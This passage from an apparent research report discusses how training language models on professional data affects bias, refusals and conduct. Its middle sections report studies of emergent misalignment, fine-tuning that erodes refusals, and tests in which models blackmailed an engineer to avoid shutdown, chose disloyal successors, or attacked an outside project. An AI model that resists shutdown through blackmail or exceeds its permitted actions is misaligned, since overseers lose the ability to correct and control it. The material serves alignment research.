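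The nurses' ratings may be biased too. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which ratings differed by race, sex, language and insurance. If nurses underrate the pain of some children, a model can learn to underrate the symptoms as those nurses describe them. A test that changes one phrase and keeps the symptoms the same would miss this, because the original rating would already be too low. The researchers also got good results on 245 handbook-style cases from another source, but if they fine-tuned the model on those same cases, the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

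Medical text can also be biased. *FairMedQA* (2025) describes a case where Anthropic's Claude estimated lung function with a formula that adjusts for race, giving inaccurate results for Black patients. Doctors used such formulas for decades, so a model could easily pick them up from older textbooks and articles.

Court decisions have a similar problem. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of how fairly language models judge cases, found that the models that predicted outcomes more accurately often showed greater bias. The paper's explanation is that models learn the courts' inequities when they learn how courts really decide. If so, training on more court decisions could improve a legal model's predictions but make it less fair. However, this pattern comes from comparing different models. A stronger test would measure one model's bias before and after training on court decisions, as the triage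 study did with nurses' ratings.

### Which data to change

A developer can reduce hostile language by removing or rewriting toxic text, or by keeping a little of it and relying on later training. If there is too little data from some groups, the developer has to get more from those groups, and adding more formal writing by professionals will usually make their share smaller. If a label measures the wrong thing, the developer has to change the label, because cleaner text or more information about each person won't correct it. Fine-tuning on expert-rated examples can make a model's output less sensitive to irrelevant details in a record, but the model will also learn any bias in the ratings.

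Owning data is the greatest advantage in correcting labels, because a hospital or insurer may be the only one with records of both what it spent and how sick people were. Checking a label can take little of that data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the fairest of the three hospital labels using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available. But having the data is not enough if nobody checks the label. The company behind the risk score had records of millions of patients, and it ran the analysis only after outside researchers contacted it with their results.

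## Whether specialised training makes a model behave better

A hospital or law firm that trains a model on its own records usually starts with a model that already declines dangerous requests. Developers teach much of this behaviour late in training, and further training can undo it even when the new data is harmless.

### Harmless data that weakened refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, two models that refused almost every harmful request. They used public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, making one pass through each collection. They then gave the models 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibited, on subjects such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table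 shows how many replies scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 18 harmful replies before training on Alpaca and 105 after. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training. Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict to some extent, so that data made only to teach helpfulness shifts the balance. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered the rate of harmful replies from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

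These models are long out of date, but newer work has found the same weakness. In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a small model with ordinary safety training complied with nearly four times as many harmful requests after it was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. A company's contracts or clinical notes could plausibly have the same effect, because they contain few examples of an assistant refusing a request.

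### Wrong advice that spread to other subjects

Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which training a model on bad answers about one narrow subject makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming.

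*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with professional advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and answer each question three times, once correctly, once with obvious errors and once with subtle ones. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy 44 general questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

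The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, whatever field the answers covered. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors.

The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. This is reassuring for a company with accurate data, but it doesn't show that training on good professional advice makes a model behave better. The test measures malice, which GPT-4o rarely shows even before this training, so it could barely detect an improvement.

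### Why bad advice might spread

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters a model learns to imitate. Pretraining text includes the words of careful doctors, con artists and fictional villains, and a model learns to continue all of them. Fine-tuning on dangerous advice makes that advice more likely, and one way it can do this is by making the model write more like a character who would give it. Such a character would probably give bad advice on other subjects too.

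A simplified version treats training as a way of working out which character wrote the examples:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × Π P(exampleᵢ | character)

Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a careful adviser over a reckless one, and the reckless adviser is twice as likely to give each bad answer. Ten bad answers shift the odds towards the reckless adviser by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. After ten more, the reckless adviser is about 1,000 times as likely. Real training adjusts weights rather than applying this formula, but the example shows how training on bad answers about cars could change a model's answers about money.

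To test the explanation, the researchers broke GPT-4o's activations down into about two million features, each with its own direction, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One of the strongest normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o's activations in that feature's direction made the model misaligned, and pushing the misaligned models' activations the other way suppressed their bad behaviour. No single feature accounted for all the bad behaviour, because different datasets produced different mixtures of it.

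The explanation also fits how easily the damage can be reversed. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, the same amount of training left 0.5 percent of answers misaligned.

In experiments that mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, models became misaligned when a quarter of the examples were wrong. With code, it took three-quarters. Professional datasets can contain that many errors, and the database queries that Zhu and colleagues corrected did. But those were honest mistakes, whereas GPT-4o was told to make the health advice wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly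 misaligned. Honest mistakes may therefore be less dangerous than deliberate errors, but a company shouldn't rely on this when the mistakes are in medical or legal advice.

### How often it happens

Later experiments have found very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8 percent of answers to questions outside the subject of the training data were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 percent after bad financial advice and 27.3 percent after bad sports advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 model gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, over 95 percent of its answers were aligned.

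*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Of 12 open-weight models, only two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented misalignment and kept over 90 percent of the improvement on the task. Where a developer couldn't choose the stopping point, a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

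The rates are hard to compare because they depend on the data, the model and the training settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports that two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. Still, the size pattern is a warning for companies that train large open-weight models, such as the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model behind the larger version of Thomson.

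A company also needs to test how the model answers harmless questions, not only whether it refuses harmful ones. The damage that Qi and colleagues found was in answers to harmful questions. But according to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), emergent misalignment mainly produces harmful answers to harmless questions, while answers to harmful questions stay much the same. A legal assistant could therefore refuse every request to forge a document and still give a client harmful advice about an ordinary dispute.

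*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from fine-tuning is broad but varies a lot between test questions, so the choice of questions affects the results. How a model represented a question internally before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

### Data given to a model early

A company that fine-tunes a model needs the model's good behaviour to last through that training. The experiments on music and chemistry showed that mixing specialised text into pretraining can help a model learn a subject. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether doing so also makes what the model learns harder to undo with later fine-tuning.

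In one experiment, researchers pretrained small models on web text with different amounts of music text mixed in, from none to one full pass through a music dataset. They then trained each model on music until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry. Before the chemistry training, all the models predicted music text about equally well. Afterwards, the models that had seen music text during pretraining had lost less of this ability.

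The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total. To correct for this, the researchers ran a version in which every model saw each music document exactly once. Moving some of the documents into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music at first but better after the chemistry training, so the benefit came at least partly from the timing.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simple network of two layers. The strength of each feature in the network is a product of two weights:

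s = w₁ × w₂

When training tries to move s towards a target t, the changes are:

change in w₁ ∝ w₂ × (t − s)  
change in w₂ ∝ w₁ × (t − s)

If both weights are zero, both changes are zero, so a feature that is missing after pretraining stays missing. The network can then learn music only by altering features it also uses for other subjects, and training on chemistry overwrites those features.

Early exposure to music text lets the network develop a separate feature for music. The feature's effective strength is αβ, where α is music's share of the pretraining data and β is the feature's strength in music text. Suppose β is 40 and the network learns only features with an effective strength above 0.5. If music makes up 2 percent of pretraining, the effective strength is 0.8 and the network learns the feature. With no music, the strength is zero and it doesn't. Training on chemistry doesn't change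 the music feature, because chemistry text doesn't activate it.

Real language models are much more complicated, and the experiments used models with at most a billion parameters. The researchers measured how well models predicted music and examples of instructions, so the results can't show whether early exposure would preserve honesty or concern for a client.

### Safety text in pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* tests behaviour more directly. Maini and colleagues scored web text from 0 to 5 for harm and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. The models then received the same ordinary safety training and were fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests after the fine-tuning.

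| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful passages rewritten with an explanation | 33.6% |
| All of the above, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| All of the above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

A language model rewrote harmful passages, keeping their information but explaining what was dangerous or wrong. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. It turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into articles that teach the same lesson.

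Removing harmful text made the models less safe, probably because they hadn't learned how to respond to it. The 4chan experiments described earlier are consistent with this. Training on company filings or journal articles may have the same effect, because they contain little abuse or incitement for a model to learn to reject.

The result also somewhat supports Wang and Levy's suggestion that a model could learn about conduct from the ethics policies in company filings, since those policies explain why certain behaviour is wrong. But Maini and colleagues created their moral lessons for this purpose and used them alongside a very large amount of rewritten text. Filings may not contain enough explanation to have a similar effect.

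The best time to add safety text is less clear. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They started adding safety text after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and gave the models only safe text until then. Starting after 20 or 60 percent often worked best, but starting at the beginning was best when the researchers used a search method to avoid harmful output. Before any further training, the model that had seen only safe text throughout was the least safe.

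### Text about how AI systems behave

These safety tests measure whether a model refuses bad requests from users. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) looked at what a model chooses when misbehaviour would help it gain power or avoid being shut down. They suspected that models misbehave partly because they learn from science fiction and safety research that describe AI systems misbehaving.

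The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They trained one model on the unchanged web text and another on the web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations, equal to about 1 percent of the text. The AI chose the good action in one set of documents and the bad action in the other.

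The model had to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 situations. In one situation, it is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in the first of the two groups of questions, but not about those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Bad action, situations covered by the documents | Bad action, other situations |
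|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement was about as large on the second group of questions, which is the fairer test. The documents about bad behaviour had a much weaker effect, and no effect on the second group. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the original model's 45 percent is more a sign that it had no clear preference for good conduct than that it preferred bad conduct.

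All the models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Its advantage had lasted through the later training. Even the model trained on bad examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, perhaps because clear examples of bad behaviour made it easier to correct.

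Getting this benefit may not require pretraining a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues took a pretrained model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. After the later training, it chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, close to the 13.2 percent for a model trained on such documents throughout. A company could try this with an open-weight model, though average scores on general tests fell by two to four points for the models trained on good examples.

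The good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The researchers used no reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models now use heavily. The models also only chose between two written options, so the results don't show what they would do during a long task, where a model can give good answers and still act badly.

### What preference training changes

Developers can also use preference training to teach good conduct after pretraining. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common way to do this without building a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises:

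L = −log σ(β × [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

Δ is the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability since training began, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the model has to move from its starting point to lower the loss.

Suppose a client asks whether to sue a former business partner. The better answer compares the cost and length of a lawsuit with a settlement, and asks what the client wants from the dispute. The worse answer recommends suing straight away. Suppose also that β is 5 and that Δ is the average change per token, so that long answers don't count for more. Before training, Δ is 0 for both answers, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training raises the average by 0.1 for the better answer and lowers it by 0.1 for the worse one, the difference in the bracket is 0.2. Multiplying by β gives 1, so the loss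 falls to −log σ(1), or about 0.31.

This formula uses only the difference between the two answers' averages. The loss would be the same if the better answer's average fell by 0.1 and the worse one's fell by 0.3, although the model would then be less likely to give either answer. Developers can prevent this by adding a second term that rewards a higher probability for the better answer.

Like a reward based on fees, DPO would teach the model to recommend suing just as efficiently if the firm marked that answer as better. Pairs based on what users like have a similar problem when the answer a user prefers isn't the one that helps them.

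### What Thomson learned from a public constitution

Thomson's developers used DPO to change the values of the Qwen models before training them on professional text. They took their standard from the Public AI Constitution, a set of principles from a project that invites public contributions and debate.

Experts asked an early model about a wide range of subjects, including political and historical questions on which credible accounts differ or governments have an official position. They edited or rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. Each revised answer was then paired with the original as the better of the two. To get more pairs, the developers had three open-weight models rewrite other answers in the same way. Another model discarded revisions that were out of date or avoided the question. Before this preference training, the developers edited the models' weights directly to weaken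 the behaviour they wanted to change.

Chen and colleagues report three safety and values scores for the original models, the realigned ones (Snowdon) and the final ones:

| Score (out of 100) | Large Qwen | Large Snowdon | Large Thomson | Small Qwen | Small Snowdon | Small Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |
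| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

Political neutrality measures whether a model avoids taking sides on contested political questions. Robustness, described earlier, is the model's score on questions with missing facts or overruled cases. Adversarial testing measures how well the model resists attempts to draw out unsafe answers.

The large model became much more neutral at the value stage, but its robustness fell, as already described, and its adversarial testing score dropped by 17.1 points. The later stages recovered most of both losses. The final model is far more neutral than Qwen, but somewhat less robust and slightly less resistant to attack. Training a model to give balanced answers on politics can evidently make it behave worse in other ways.

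Chen and colleagues also say that realignment reduced refusals of unsafe requests by only 0.8 percentage points. That figure comes from a different test, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it doesn't contradict the larger fall in adversarial testing. A developer who ran only that test might have missed most of the damage.

Nearly three-quarters of the large model's gain in neutrality came before it trained on the legal text, so that text can't explain most of the gain. The rest came during stages that included the professional documents, but also more preference training and reinforcement learning that rewarded safety and following the constitution. The published scores don't separate these effects. Some general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (93.3) and GLM-5.2 (91.0), score nearly as well without Thomson Reuters' documents.

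Experts contributed to the improvement mainly through their judgements about how a model should answer. To find out whether legal text also affects how the model behaves, the developers could train two copies of Snowdon, one on legal text and the other on an equal amount of general text. They would then have to give both copies the same later training.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Preference pairs show a model which answer is better, but they needn't explain why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations help. Anthropic had earlier put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 percent of the time, according to the passages quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so on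 that test.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. In one comparison, summarised in clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to the same examples lowered it to 3 percent.

The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. In these examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through. The model gave advice in training but had to make the choice itself in the test. Even so, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

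The advice training also had wider benefits, whereas training on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems helped too, which fits the results of *Alignment Pretraining*.

According to ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic considered two explanations for the original misbehaviour. Later training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from pretraining and later training failed to suppress it. Anthropic favoured the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a company that builds on an open-weight model may also inherit bad tendencies that training on its own professional text does not correct.

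Professional records could contain lessons like those Kutasov and colleagues created. A law firm's files might include a letter explaining to a client why hiding a document would be wrong as well as risky. Contracts and most case law contain far less such advice. To train a model on these letters, a firm would probably have to select them, remove confidential details and rewrite them as examples of an assistant helping a client.

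### How far good conduct carries over

The improvement on Anthropic's test doesn't guarantee good conduct in other situations. Mythos 5, a later Claude model than Haiku 4.5, attacked an outside software project during a security exercise. In a December 2026 update, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

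The effects of training for good conduct also have to last through any later training. In a study of AI agents that carried out alignment training, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters for a company that adds a long stage of practice on professional work, as Harvey did with Tenet. Early exposure might make good conduct more durable, but the experiments that support this idea included far less subsequent training.

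The content that improved conduct in these experiments showed a good response to a difficult choice, often with reasons. Some of it was about AI systems and some about people. Little of it was ordinary professional text, and none of the experiments shows that learning facts about law or medicine makes a model more honest or more concerned for a client. However, training on deliberately bad professional advice can make a model behave worse on many other subjects.

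A law firm that wants its assistant to recommend a settlement when that is best for the client should therefore train it on examples of such recommendations, with the reasons for them, and have experienced lawyers check the examples. It should test the assistant after every later round of training, with ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones. The tests should include cases where good advice would cost the firm money.

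## Whether data on human choices teaches a model what people want

To test how well a model understands what people want, researchers give it some information about a person or group and ask it to predict what they will choose or say in a new situation. They then compare the prediction with what people actually chose or said, whether or not it was good for them. The test doesn't measure how the model itself behaves.

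Researchers need to compare the trained model with both its untrained version and a simple rule, such as predicting that everyone will give their group's most common answer, because such rules can be surprisingly hard to outperform.

### Ten million choices

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They collected about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote out each person's session as text. In one experiment, a person picks slot machine B or C, sees how many points it gave, and picks again. In others, people choose between lotteries, remember letters or say which of three objects is the odd one out.

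The researchers fine-tuned Llama on this dataset, called Psych-101, by adding new parameters equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Training penalised the model only for mispredicting people's choices, not the rest of the text. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data for testing.

The score is the average penalty on the choices in each test, calculated as in next-word training. A score of L means that the model typically gave a probability of e⁻ᴸ to the choice a person really made, and this probability is shown in brackets below. The cognitive models are sets of equations that psychologists wrote for particular experiments, for example to describe how people learn from rewards.

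| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot machine task with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur predicted the choices of new people better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. In the second test, the researchers replaced a story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets, and Centaur kept most of its lead. The third test used a type of slot machine task that wasn't in the training data, and the cognitive model did little better than guessing at random among the three options. The last test, on logical reasoning, was the furthest from the training data because Psych-101 contains no experiments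 on that subject, but training still helped. Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six other kinds of new experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

These are large gains over the untrained model. But most of the experiments ask people to earn points or answer correctly, so the researchers set the goal. Centaur therefore mainly learned how people pursue a given goal, including the mistakes they make, whereas a lawyer usually needs to know which goal the client has.

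### Reading the task or continuing a pattern

People tend to repeat their choices. Someone who has rejected the last eight trees in a gardening experiment will probably reject the ninth, and a model can predict this without using any information about the tree. Several critics suspected that Centaur relied on such patterns.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even when given only the past choices, without the task. In other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when given the task without the past choices.

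Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Given only a list of earlier choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. It beat them on all four when the instructions were replaced with an order to always answer J, although a model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices very badly. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. However, it did best on every task when it had the original text, so it was using some of the information they removed.

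The test with the false instruction is also weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the participants plainly had not pressed J every time. If the record of their behaviour contradicted the instruction, ignoring the instruction was correct.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of eight models' predictive ability survived:

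R = (ln k − L_reduced) / (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the loss from giving each option the same probability. With two options, ln k is about 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.49 with the full text and 0.59 with the reduced text, it keeps half of its advantage over guessing, so R is 0.5.

| Text the model received | Ability retained (R) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
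| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with what people saw and the results they got replaced by words such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. Removing the details of what people saw and what happened after each choice made the models worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough in most experiments, although Oh and Gobet say that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two sequential tasks it came from.

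The models had trained on complete descriptions, so some of the collapse may have come from their unfamiliarity with text full of placeholders. Training another copy on past choices alone would show how well the shortcut can do. Gobet also tested their own models rather than Centaur. Even so, their result makes it unlikely that models trained on Psych-101 learn only to continue patterns.

### Predicting the next choice or a whole sequence

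A model can predict individual choices well and still fail to reproduce how people behave over time. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, halfway through, when the better machine stops paying. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player that follows this rule never switches.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur in a game like this one. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less reliably to a change in which machine was better, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it predicted came from a standard learning model, not from people.

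Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people on the same task (54.1 against 52.8 on average) and explored in a similar way. Different behaviour can produce similar totals, but the two groups disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

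In a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, people have to notice when the sorting rule changes. A model built for that test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and its own play was more like theirs. Centaur made many more errors than people do, mostly by sticking to an old rule or abandoning a correct one.

Centaur also failed when pushed beyond ordinary experiments. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human thought, and that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. Someone who only wants forecasts can do without an explanation, but the missing limits are a greater concern. An AI legal assistant with the same fault might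 respond as if a client remembered every clause of a forty-page settlement offer.

### Surveys and experiments on attitudes

Surveys directly record people's opinions, which are closer to what an assistant needs to know. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how groups of Americans answer opinion polls. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one group, such as people living in the South, answered one question.

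They trained each model to match the whole spread of a group's answers, using the loss:

L = Σ p_people(a) × log [p_people(a) / p_model(a)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. If half of a group thinks something very likely and half thinks it very unlikely, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of 50 percent. A model trained only on the most common answer would leave out the view of half the group, and one trained on the average would predict an answer in the middle that nobody gave.

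The researchers tested the models on polls they had not trained on, covering 22 groups. One set came from the same polling organisation and the other from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured the distance between predicted and real answers, counting both how much probability was in the wrong place and how far along the scale it would have to move. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

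| Prediction | Same organisation | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| General model told which group to imitate | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is roughly the best possible score, because even two samples of the same people differ by chance. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the general model and that limit on the first set, and half of it on the second. Before training, the smaller Llama-2-7B was almost no better than predicting an even split on the General Social Survey (0.206). After training it scored 0.121, much better than the untrained model ten times its size. Showing the models five similar questions with their answers, instead of training them, usually didn't help.

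An even split is a weak baseline. For a question that pollsters have already asked, the national result would be a better one, since Southerners' answers are probably closer to it than to an even split. A trained model would be most useful for new questions, which have no national result. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, so a current one might need less of this training.

Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, did similar work with 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies that were new to it were 26 percent closer to people's answers than those of the Qwen model it started from, and 13 percent closer than GPT-4o's. When they trained a model on some versions of an experiment and tested it on the others, the improvement was 71 percent. For example, a charity might test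 one appeal describing a single child and another giving statistics. Knowing how people responded to the first makes their response to the second much easier to predict.

### Predicting one person

A model can predict exactly how a group divides without being able to predict which side a particular person is on. In 2024 Park and colleagues gave language models transcripts of interviews with individual people and had them answer questions as those people would. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) explains that each person took the same battery of studies twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always repeat their own answers. On the General Social Survey, the simulations predicted a person's later answers 85 percent as accurately as that person's earlier answers did.

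The same paper points out that the right baseline is unclear, because simply knowing the most common answers does much better than chance. Suppose people repeat 80 percent of their answers and the simulation gets 68 percent right, which is 85 percent of the maximum. If the most common answer to each question is right 60 percent of the time, the interview has added only 8 points. (All but the 85 percent are invented.)

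Later researchers have called such simulations digital twins. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions each, which took a total of about two and a half hours per person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares how people from this group and their twins answered the same questions in further studies, and identifies five ways in which the twins misrepresent the people they copy. The researchers put each person's answers in the model's prompt instead of training on them, so the method is closer to retrieval than to specialised training.

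Brief facts about a person did little to help models predict that person's choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built a larger dataset of experiments, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. They added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the text the models were given. The effect was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, and it was no larger in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. Much of Psych-201 consists of laboratory tasks, and a person's nationality may predict political opinions better than it predicts answers to word puzzles.

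The most ambitious recent model of individuals is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on questionnaires, essays, social media posts and published experiments. In training, the model might receive some of a person's answers about family and work and have to predict whether that person thinks cheating on taxes can be justified. They also trained it to estimate 109 psychological traits from the same records, so that its representation of the person would be useful for more than one question.

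Across 29 kinds of data, Chiron correctly predicted 50.4 percent of individuals' answers, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 percent for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all from late 2026. A small model trained on the right data beat much stronger general ones, which counts against the view that general models soon catch up. But Chiron still got about half the answers wrong, and the figures are hard to judge without knowing how often guessing the most common answer would have been right.

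Chiron estimated people's traits from their writing, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with those people's questionnaire scores, against 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. At that correlation, the estimates account for about 15 percent of the variation in the scores (0.39 squared). Estimates this accurate may be useful to a researcher studying thousands of people, but they are a poor basis for telling one client what they want.

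Ye and colleagues also had Chiron simulate the results of experiments. General models tend to give answers that are too alike, which exaggerates the effect of whatever the experiment changed. The usual measure of an effect is:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If two groups differ by half a point and the standard deviation is 1.5, d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) is 0.33. If a model reproduces the difference but with a standard deviation of only 0.3, d rises to 1.67. Across 25 effects from experiments that Chiron had not trained on, its estimates of d were off by 0.22 on average. That is far less than the general models' average errors of 1.25 to 3.90, but about as large as many real effects in psychology.

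### What averaging hides

Developers can lose information before training begins if they combine the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose a firm has clients in two countries and asks 1,000 of them to choose between two letters saying a case is weak, one blunt and one tactful. In the first country, 540 of 600 clients prefer the blunt letter, but in the second only 40 of 400 do. If the firm combines the answers, it records only that 580 of the 1,000 clients prefer the blunt letter.

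A standard reward model gives each letter a score so that the gap between them matches the share p of people who prefer the first:

score(blunt) − score(tactful) = log [p / (1 − p)]

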